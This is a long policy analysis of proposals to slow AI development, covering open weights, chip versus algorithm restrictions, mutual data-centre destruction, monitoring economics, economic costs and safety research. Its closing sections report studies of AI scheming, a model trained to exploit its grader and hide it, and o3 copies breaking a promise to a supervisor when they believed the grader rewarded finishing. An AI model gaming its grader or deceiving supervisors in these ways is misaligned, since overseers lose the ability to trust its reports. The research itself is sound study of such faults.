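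Mozilla reports, however, that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A White House plan for voluntary review of advanced models would exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Some companies also oppose a blanket ban, as the title of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) indicates.

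*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers could publish the weights of models they had shown to be safe, and would withhold or restrict models that posed a credible threat of misuse. This would preserve much of the value of open models. But a mistaken approval could not be undone, so the tests would need a wide safety margin to account for abilities that users discover later.

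Plan A would ban open weights. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* opposes this ban for privacy reasons. Open weights let a medium-sized company process confidential material on its own servers, and let small firms sell private AI services. The paper compares open weights to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it if a government starts to watch them.

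In reply, one of the plan's authors said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban. The author conceded that terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that defences would be strong enough by then. The reply doesn't cover covert projects. If downloadable models become good at AI research, a covert project could use them to do its research without the logs that Plan A requires at official sites.

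## Whether to hold back algorithms or hardware

Any long slowdown will build up an overhang of either unused chips or unused methods, so governments have to choose between them. The AI Futures Project would hold back algorithms and let chips accumulate. Several critics would do the reverse.

### The rebound after a restriction

Effective compute has recently grown 12× a year. If that continued during a six-month pause on larger training runs, developers could make a 3.5-fold jump (√12) when the pause ended. felipecalerof adds that investors would then have reason to pay for a larger run than before, because each dollar would buy a more capable model.

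A simple calculation shows why an early pause may add no time in the critical window for safety work. Suppose the window runs from 100 to 1,000 times today's effective compute. The time AI spends in it depends only on how fast effective compute is growing at that point:

time in window = log 10 ÷ log 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months

A six-month pause today doesn't change this figure. If AI reached the window while the rebound was still under way and growth was 20× a year, the time would fall to about nine months. A slowdown that held growth to 3.5× a year throughout the window would give researchers 22 months.

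An early pause does the most damage when it is long and severe and ends shortly before the window. If it ends well before the window, the overhang has time to run out. An early pause can still help with preparations that don't need advanced AI, such as registering chips and installing monitors. Plan A would use its opening stop for this.

Keeping the restriction in place avoids the rebound but not the overhang. As chips and methods improve, passing the limit becomes cheaper, so more countries and companies can do it, and whoever breaks the agreement gains more. If the overhang grows too large, felipecalerof thinks governments can either let capabilities rise faster or restrict the chips and research that add to it, at a high cost.

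A long cap on research may partly limit the hardware overhang. Chipmakers cut costs through practice and mass production, so if a five-year cap reduced demand for chips, chips would also improve more slowly. A six-month pause is too short to have this effect. felipecalerof isn't confident about the size of the effect, which depends on how much demand would fall. A slowly rising cap could also stay in force until training runs reached physical limits, such as delays in moving data between chips, and by then there might be little overhang left.

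### Why Plan A lets computing grow

Plan A would not reduce demand for chips. Its largest training runs would grow from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, according to Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms. That is about 4.6× a year, slightly faster than the recent growth of about 4×.

Compute growth at that rate would undo much of the benefit of slower algorithms. Even if algorithmic progress stopped, effective compute would still grow at about 60% of its recent pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. Plan A therefore also needs its capability ceiling, and it expects developers to spend some of the extra compute on safer but less efficient designs.

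The AI Futures Project prefers this route because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. Astral Codex Ten writes that, under the plan, auditors in chip factories would make sure every new chip went to a monitored site. But the project expects about two thirds of algorithmic progress to leak under its transparency rules. If most improvement came from larger training runs, a covert project could copy the published methods but would still lack the chips to use them fully.

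### What more chips would do to a race

The extra chips become dangerous if the agreement collapses. One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Countries would then resume racing with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the chips to flammable structures that a city builds while holding back a fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build a better one faster. In Plan A, the world's computing stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and between 1.3× and 2× a year from 2034 to 2040. The stock grows roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

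Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, and a 10,000-fold increase is four:

2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or about 600 times as fast

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

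The result is very sensitive to the fivefold figure, so the table repeats the calculation with other values. The AI Futures Project has elsewhere estimated that a tenfold cut in compute would make progress six times slower, with an upper estimate of eight, and the table assumes that the same ratio applies to an increase. Gan's model of an AI pause assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives 3.2 for a tenfold increase.

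| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Time for a year's progress in 2033 | Time for a year's progress in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5× | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6× | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8× | 6 days | 2 hours |

All the times for 2040 are probably too short. A commenter on another posting of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. If such waiting makes up 5% of the year's work, about 18 days, a 600-fold speed-up of everything else would reduce the year to about 19 days, an overall speed-up of only 19×. Governments would still have very little time to respond.

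Under Plan A, published methods that governments had forbidden would also accumulate. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use all of them on a far larger stock of chips. More countries and companies would be able to do this each year as their computing power grew.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Forethought accepts that a faster intelligence explosion adds little danger if one at the ordinary speed would almost certainly end in disaster. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A's build-out could make one possible.

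### Mutual destruction of data centres

Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the agreement, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would keep a protected reserve of chips, and its share of the reserved chips would roughly match its share of computing power before the agreement.

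Forethought doubts that a government would detect a breach in time. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new model and methods to a safe place. Destroying the data centres could also take too long if the cheating country had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and flown in troops to defend the site.

Its greatest uncertainty is whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, because the United States would then destroy China's. China would also lose relative strength. In the 2040 scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing and the United States has 35%, but China has 8% of the protected reserves and the United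 States has 80%. China's computing would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Destroying data centres would not be enough if the cheating country could quickly rebuild them. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and much of its robot industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that AI systems could launch the attack automatically when they detected a breach. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies, and no one has yet shown that monitoring can be reliable enough for this.

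### Limiting hardware first

Forethought's alternative is to ban new AI data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Because the stock of chips would stay small, an intelligence explosion would be slower if the agreement broke down, and the two countries would not need to hold each other's economies hostage.

It accepts that this has two large drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable language are probably safer than small, highly efficient ones that don't. Better software would also leak to covert projects. Governments could reduce the leakage by tightening security, favouring methods that need a lot of compute, and designing software to run well only on the chips at approved sites.

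Forethought doesn't claim to know which route is safer, but it would let software advance first because switching later would be easier. If governments found that they couldn't make the new designs safe, they could build more data centres and rely on scale instead, although construction would take time. If they let hardware advance first and then found that they couldn't verify the limits on software, they would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories, which the owners would resist.

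This argument leaves out the fact that software progress is also hard to reverse, because governments can't recall a method once researchers know it. Starting with software keeps more options open only if a small project can't do harm with the early methods, so it depends on finding methods that need large data centres.

### Restricting the chip supply

One contributor to *AI 2040* prefers a variant called "Plan A*", which would keep much of Plan A but heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving, though the shortage would slow their progress. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, this contributor estimates that the policy could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Another participant ranks it among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

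Past rates of progress suggest a smaller gain if governments only freeze the stock of chips. Suppose AI would otherwise automate AI research in two years, close to Kokotajlo's median estimate, and effective compute would grow 12× a year until then, or 144-fold in total. With the stock frozen, better algorithms would take about eight years to supply the same increase if their efficiency doubled every 13 months, or about 12 years if it rose 1.5× a year. To gain 15 to 30 years, governments would probably have to reduce the stock, or a shortage of chips for experiments would have to slow algorithmic progress below these rates. Automating parts of the research could instead speed up that progress.

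A more drastic proposal from the same discussion is to dismantle the chip supply chain. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many existing chips, the advanced factories and the lithography machines that print the circuits. They would also disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The participant who proposed this thinks that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart immediately if the agreement collapsed, and governments would have time to negotiate again.

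This proposal relies on controlling physical objects, and its supporter trusts governments to do that much better than they could judge new datasets and training methods. A Plan A author replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more dangerous. A project with 100,000 hidden chips might have the most powerful AI in a world without data centres, but would have little influence in a world full of them. If the chips were H100s running at 50% utilisation, they could repeat the largest known training run of late 2025 in under four months. A run of 10^32 FLOP, Plan A's level for 2035, would take them more than 60,000 years.

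The supporter answered that hidden chips would wear out after about five years of use and that a covert project could not replace them. If half failed every five years, 25,000 of the 100,000 would remain after ten years. The project would also struggle to turn a clever AI into military power without drawing attention, because the world would have few robots or data centres for the AI to take over. Under Plan A, by contrast, a covert AI could try to seize part of an enormous automated economy.

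Another project member objected that a halt in capabilities would waste much of the delay, since researchers could not use stronger AI to prepare for what came next. The supporter expects a long delay to help anyway, because countries may become more stable and friendly over several decades. The case for dismantling the supply chain therefore assumes that the agreement would last a long time, or that governments would revive it while the factories were being rebuilt.

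### More compute makes better methods easier to find

Plan A also assumes that governments can hold back algorithms while computing grows. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms give a reason to doubt this. Researchers may miss such an algorithm in a small experiment, but nobody would overlook it in a large experiment where it was 100 times as efficient.

If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, researchers would need less skill to find it than they did in 2017. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat the older LSTM design, because mistakes might reduce its advantage from 1,000× to 100× but would not hide it. Larger training runs may also make entirely new kinds of methods worthwhile.

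Delay can therefore make a discovery more disruptive. In the projections by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 33-fold as training compute rises from 3 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a new method's advantage grew at the same rate, it would be about 20 times as large at 10^32 FLOP as at 10^26. A government that banned the method in 2026 and lost control of it in 2035 would face a much bigger jump than if it had allowed the method from the start.

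The AI Futures Project welcomes some methods of this kind because they are of little use to a small covert project. But they would be most valuable to a country that openly broke the agreement and kept its large data centres. Favouring these methods, as Plan A does, therefore reduces the danger from hidden chips but increases the danger if the agreement breaks down, so the threat to destroy data centres becomes even more important.

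### How chip growth shortens the time to respond

In Gan's model (November 2026) of a leader and a follower six months behind, more chips also leave less time to respond to cheating during a pause. The follower gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so a secret effort to catch up would at first take 12 months instead of six.

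The model assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. Because compute doubles every six months, the follower's potential research speed doubles every year, and its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

Whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring depends on what they stand to gain. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, an undetected breach is worth 3.2 to the country that commits it, and a breach that the other side detects in time is worth 1.0, the same as an open race. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

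3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. As the time available for detection shrinks, the inspectors need more resources to keep p that high. The limit of 18.9 months is the point at which monitoring costs more than the 1.5 units that each country gains from cooperating.

If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is 31.8 months, but for a different reason. By then, only 4.2 months of the example's 36-month pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, and this part of the model no longer applies. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation at the original monitoring cost fails after 10.9 months.

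Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating, the cost of monitoring, the growth in compute and its effect on research. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. But in the main example, the leader would restart after 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even though a follower that cheated from the first day would have overtaken it.

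A 32% chance of detection is also a weak safeguard, since 68% of attempts would succeed. To reduce that share to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries in the example would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either is willing to pay for.

The time to respond is shorter when the rivals are more alike. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. Plan A would make the rivals more alike by raising China's computing power from about a tenth of America's to more than half and giving both countries the same published methods.

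But Plan A's computing would grow more slowly during its pause from 2035 to 2040 than Gan's example assumes. Gan gives a formula for two equal rivals:

time to respond = ln[1 + (e^(12g) − 1) × e^(−g × d)] ÷ g

Here d is the number of months since the pause began and g is the monthly growth rate of research speed, which is half that of computing power. The 12 is the number of months a secret advance takes to become decisive at the start of the pause. The table applies the formula to Plan A's range of growth rates and keeps Gan's other assumptions, under which cooperation fails when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months.

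| Yearly growth in computing power | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 4× (Gan's assumption) | 12 months |
| 2× (top of Plan A's range) | 22 months |
| 1.6× (middle of the range) | 32 months |
| 1.26× (bottom of the range) | 60 months |
| No growth | No limit from this cause |

Plan A's five-year pause would last its full term only at the lowest rates in the range. Cheaper monitoring would help at every rate, but slowing chip growth is more dependable, because governments can count factories more easily than they can predict the cost of inspections. The two governments could build data centres while capabilities were still rising and stop adding to them when the pause began. This would keep the time to respond from shrinking, but the chips already built would still speed up a race if the agreement failed.

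## The economic cost of each restriction

A slowdown could have three economic costs. AI companies and their customers could lose what they gain from models already in use. Investors could lose money they have put into chips and data centres in the hope of better models. And everyone would wait longer for whatever benefits those better models would bring.

A training cap does not reduce companies' existing income, but it devalues investment and delays better models. A stop on chip production harms investment the most. Of the three, only a deployment limit immediately reduces existing income.

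### Income and promised spending

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November. At those rates, their combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year. Neither company made an operating profit. Anthropic lost $567 million and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted measure.

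Fortune reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on its sales growing several times over. A restriction that didn't reduce its current income could still leave it unable to pay its suppliers.

Companies don't publish how they divide their computing power between research and customers. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that leading companies use "maybe half" for research and training. Gan assumes that 50% goes to capabilities research and 5% to safety research, which leaves 45% for customers.

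### Three restrictions compared

A rough calculation for a company of Anthropic's size shows where the costs fall. It assumes that:

- Sales start at $68 billion a year and would double within a year if nothing restricted them. This is slower than Anthropic's recent growth.
- Half of that growth would come from better models, and half from more chips serving more customers.
- The company spends $90 billion a year on new computing, a tenth of its commitments, divided equally between research and customers.
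- A training cap stops all improvement in models. A stop on chip production prevents expansion and half of the improvement, because better methods supply the rest. A deployment limit halves the use of every model.

| Restriction, after one year | Existing yearly sales lost | Growth in yearly sales lost | Cut in spending on new computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | None | $34 billion | $45 billion |
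| Stop on chip production | None | $51 billion | $90 billion |
| Deployment limit | $34 billion | $34 billion | $22.5 billion |

The columns shouldn't be added together because they measure different kinds of loss. A lost sale leaves a customer without something useful, while a cancelled chip order hurts the chipmaker, but the engineers and electricity can eventually go to other work.

The ranking depends on how much of the growth comes from better models. If that share were 80% instead of 50%, a training cap would cost $54 billion of growth and a stop on chip production would cost $41 billion.

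The table also omits what the company could do with its idle research chips. Under Kokotajlo's rule that 80% of computing must serve customers, a company that now uses half for customers could use 60% more computing to serve them. Kokotajlo expects the rule to slow AI progress by perhaps 25% to 50%, lower prices a little and do the economy no harm. Customers would probably gain in the short run. If it sold 60% more, the company's revenue would rise only if prices fell by less than 37.5%.

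A halt to chip production becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. If half of all chips fail within five years, capacity shrinks by about 13% a year, and companies eventually have to turn away existing customers. Owners would keep old chips running longer, which would reduce the loss. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* finds that small changes in how long AI chips stay useful shift total spending on the build-out by hundreds of billions of dollars.

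### Effects on the wider economy

A sudden fall in AI investment could cause a recession. Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might already be in recession if not for the technology industry's AI spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios reported that AI investment was one reason the government had revised the figure upwards.

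Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose a country spends 2% of its output on AI data centres. If that spending rises by half in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth. If the spending then halves, it subtracts one and a half points. The effect on the United States would be smaller, because part of the money buys imported chips. A limit that tightened on a published schedule would do less damage than an overnight stop, because companies could finish projects they had started and order less for new ones.

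Owners of unfinished data centres would be among those who lose most from an overnight stop. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million, or over 5% of the centre's total value. At that rate, a moratorium that delayed 10 gigawatts of new capacity by a year would cost the owners more than $50 billion.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank IFP recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments plan in advance how to keep AI companies commercially viable during IFP's proposed shift away from risky research. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, so they favour preparations that would be cheap, or useful anyway, if the feared acceleration never came.

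### The cost of verification

Kokotajlo estimates that monitoring equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is small compared with any of these losses. If all of Anthropic's $895 billion were spent on new data centres, the equipment would add $0.9 billion to $9 billion.

By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a delay of about ten weeks costs a data centre's owner 1% of the centre's value. Waiting for inspectors could therefore easily cost more than the equipment they install.

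The largest cost could come from lacking verification technology. Governments that can't tell whether computing is being used for research or customer service would have to restrict both. Fist and colleagues warn that without this technology a slowdown could turn into a pause, and report that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it.

### Fast growth during a slowdown

Plan A argues that its slowdown would not make people poorer. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Semafor. In its scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Governments then hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing and robots, and they pay the proceeds to citizens. This dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices, according to Astral Codex Ten.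 By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

In this argument, AI systems and robots count as extra workers. If they can do everything people can, the workforce grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which Kokotajlo puts at one or two doublings a year. This adds little to economic growth while AI workers are few. If they produce 1% of output and double every year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%, total growth is about 3%. Total growth rises to about 85% once they produce 85% of output.

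*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for such growth and concludes that it is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Even with plenty of robots, growth could be held back by regulation, such as restrictions on building, or by physical bottlenecks, such as shortages of electricity or copper.

Even if the forecast is right, it applies only to a plan like Plan A, which lets AI reach the level of top experts and allows data centre construction to continue. The MIRI agreement would prohibit new models of that ability and the unsupervised build-up of chips, so its supporters can't cite the forecast growth as evidence that a halt would cost little.

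Kokotajlo guesses, more modestly, that if AI were frozen at today's level, existing models would still transform the economy over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did, because businesses have barely begun to find uses for them. That seems reasonable, but he assumes that companies keep building data centres to run the models. A training cap would allow this, but a stop on chip production or a strict deployment limit would remove much of the benefit.

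Some supporters of faster AI, such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, would still object to slowing down. Astral Codex Ten replies that progress under Plan A's slowdown would be faster than the progress they imagine without one, with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. It concedes that if AI is on course for only modest innovations in the 2040s, its whole argument is wrong. The worst case for a slowdown is that AI would have been enormously useful and never very dangerous, so the world would have given up years of benefits for little safety.

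### Estimates of lost output

Few economists have estimated the cost of a slowdown directly, but several have compared futures with more and less capable AI.

RAND simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that economies using autonomous AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than economies that limited AI to tools. It says this gap would make the agent economies nearly four times larger by 2045. A steady gap of 3.8 points compounds to about a twofold difference over 20 years, so the fourfold figure may instead compare the agent economies in 2045 with their own size in 2025. The simulation assumes that researchers have already solved the safety problems that a slowdown is meant to give them time to solve.

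Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected much less. They forecast US output in 2050 of $54.7 trillion if AI progresses rapidly, 25% more than their overall forecast of $43.7 trillion. On average, they gave a 14% probability to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and runs factories by 2030.

Forecasts over shorter periods vary even more. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 8.3% higher by 2030 in one scenario and 32% higher in an extreme one. The economists Wachter and Wachter calculated that it would take between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional growth by 2030 to justify the scale of AI investment. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about how much growth a restriction would prevent. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*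 (2026) also calls AI's future effect uncertain and concentrates on what economists can measure today.

A one-year delay costs roughly one year of the additional growth, and the economy stays that much smaller until the growth ends or it catches up. For an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, the loss would be

- $450 billion a year if AI adds 1.5 points to annual growth
- $1.1 trillion a year if AI adds 3.8 points

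Either figure is several times the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, so delayed benefits are probably the largest cost of a slowdown. They are also the least certain. After a ten-year delay, the economy would lack output equal to 16% of its size at the lower rate and 45% at the higher.

A training cap might avoid much of the loss implied by the lower figure, though. That figure comes from a March 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, listed in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). If the forecast was right about the models people expected then, today's much stronger models can probably deliver that growth without further training. A deployment limit, however, would put that growth at risk.

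### The price of delay in lives

Measures of economic output don't count the people who die waiting for better medicine, and those deaths may matter most. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, but a failed one might kill everybody.

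Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medical promise. If people gained only 20 years, it would fall to 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

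Governments considering a slowdown are choosing when to launch, however, and waiting helps if safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before the launch and a much lower one afterwards. With no discounting of future years, it pays to wait as long as

risk > (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay under these assumptions, counted from the day a launch becomes possible. A risk that falls by 10% a year loses a tenth of what remains each year.

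| Risk of catastrophe at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the delay for little benefit. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough.

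Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of delay. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but around 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. The constant rate is too high at first because people with 40 years left to live mostly die towards the end of that period. With a rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but correcting the death rate could easily turn a case for haste into a case for Plan A.

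Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less, but it shortens the delay if life after superintelligence would be far better as well as longer. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor also favours an earlier launch, since they have the least to lose and are least able to wait.

Bostrom also argues that if safety research goes fastest once people can study the finished system, the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. This favours a capability limit that takes effect late over a training cap that starts now. The plan also requires a company to hold a dangerous system safely while researchers study it, and Kokotajlo expects the research to take far longer than a few months.

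Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might cause a recession, after which people would see the world as a struggle over limited resources, or it might become a permanent ban.

The calculation counts only people who are alive today. If future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in extinction risk, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic feared that people would quote the narrow result as a general argument for speed. The reply was that the paper examines one component of a moral view and doesn't give an all-things-considered answer. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

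### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a related problem in 2024, which Bostrom summarises. AI makes people richer every year it runs but also carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, and a planner has to decide how long to run it. In a simple version, the planner should continue as long as

growth in consumption > yearly risk × value of a year of life

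with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, there is no growth without it, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner gains 10% and loses 6%, so AI should run. At 2% the loss is 12%, and it should never start.

As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point the planner should stop. The table shows when that point comes, under two assumptions about how quickly extra income loses value. The total risk over the period is in brackets.

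| Yearly risk of extinction | Every doubling of income is equally valuable | Each doubling is worth half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years (50%) | 11 years (5%) |
| 1% | 40 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4%) |
| 2% | Never start | Never start |

How much people value additional wealth matters as much here as the risk. Someone who thinks rich countries already have most of what makes life good should accept very little risk for growth, however fast.

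Jones also found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI reduces deaths from other causes. The planner is then weighing the lives AI might end against the lives it might save, and saving lives doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. The economic case against a long slowdown is therefore strongest if advanced AI would soon bring large medical gains, and weaker if it would mainly produce more goods. Medical AI that stayed legal under a training cap, as the MIRI agreement's exemptions would allow, could reduce the losses from waiting.

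## Safety research that could continue

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. In Bostrom's calculation, the best length for a delay depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. An agreement affects that speed by limiting which experiments researchers may run. Much of this work is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it needs little more than pen and paper, but some needs models that a strict agreement would forbid.

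### What each kind of research needs

| Kind of research | What it needs | Under the MIRI agreement | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | People, hardly any computing | Free, unless it would help build stronger AI | Free |
| Interpretability and behavioural tests | Existing models and chips to run them | Free, but in a monitored facility above 16 H100s | Free, and on newer models too |
| Small models trained to show a fault | Modest training runs | Free below 10^22 FLOP, with permission up to 10^24 | Free |
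| Comparing stages of a large training run | Copies of the model saved during the run | Only with copies that already exist | New runs possible below the capability ceiling |
| Research done by advanced AI | Strong models and many chips | Only with today's models | Stronger models, under close supervision |

A halt would hardly affect theorists, who look for things like mathematical guarantees about how a trained system will behave. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would restrict "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. But the agreement's list of research that governments should encourage includes drug discovery and climate modelling, not safety. A theory of why some training methods produce reliable goals might also show how to train more capable models, and officials would have to decide which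 mattered more. The broader draft, *Article VIII*, has no exemption for safety work either.

Behavioural tests do not require training a model. For example, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research tested existing models for scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in several leading models. Under the MIRI agreement, anyone could repeat such tests on a model with public weights. For other models, researchers would still need the owner's permission.

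The training limits matter more for experiments that change a model. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's technical body exempt "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities deemed safe" from those limits. Safety evaluations are the only safety research that list names. A team that wanted to train a large model in a new, safer way would have to argue that its project fell under "other activities", and either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

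Many experiments are too small to need one. Training takes roughly this much computing:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A team could therefore train an existing 70-billion-weight model on about 24 billion more tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP. If the team trained a model from scratch at the common ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the model could have about 9 billion weights without permission, or about 91 billion with it.

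Safety researchers often use small training runs to give a model a known fault, then check whether their methods can find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one such model, which exploits flaws in the program that scores its answers and conceals this. Four teams had earlier investigated a similar model without knowing what was wrong with it.

A new safety training method would face a different obstacle, because it would not be on the approved list for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Its inventors would have to show that it worked in small models and then persuade officials to add it before anyone could try it in a larger one.

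### A test case from OpenAI's o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that may come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to do whatever it believes the grading program rewards, even when its developers want something else. Nobody can see this fault while the grading program rewards what the developers want.

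To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos saying that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task in which the model promised a supervisor not to use an editing tool but could finish only by using it.

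The researchers did this with two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, one saved early in its reinforcement learning and one saved late, both before any safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early copy and multiplied them by about 68 in the late copy.

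The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in computer code, on four copies from the same run. The tendency to side with the grader rose on average across 14 coding tests. It rose clearly on some, but the evidence was mixed on others.

Once the copies existed, the study took little compute. The coding tests took 36 small training runs for each of the four copies, or 144 runs of about 20 million tokens each. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but a single run would reach 10^22 FLOP only if o3 used more than 80 trillion weights per token, far more than any known model. All 144 runs together would reach it if o3 used more than about 580 billion.

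The researchers first checked their method on gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion weights per token. Each training run on that model took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 20 minutes on one H100 running at half its peak speed.

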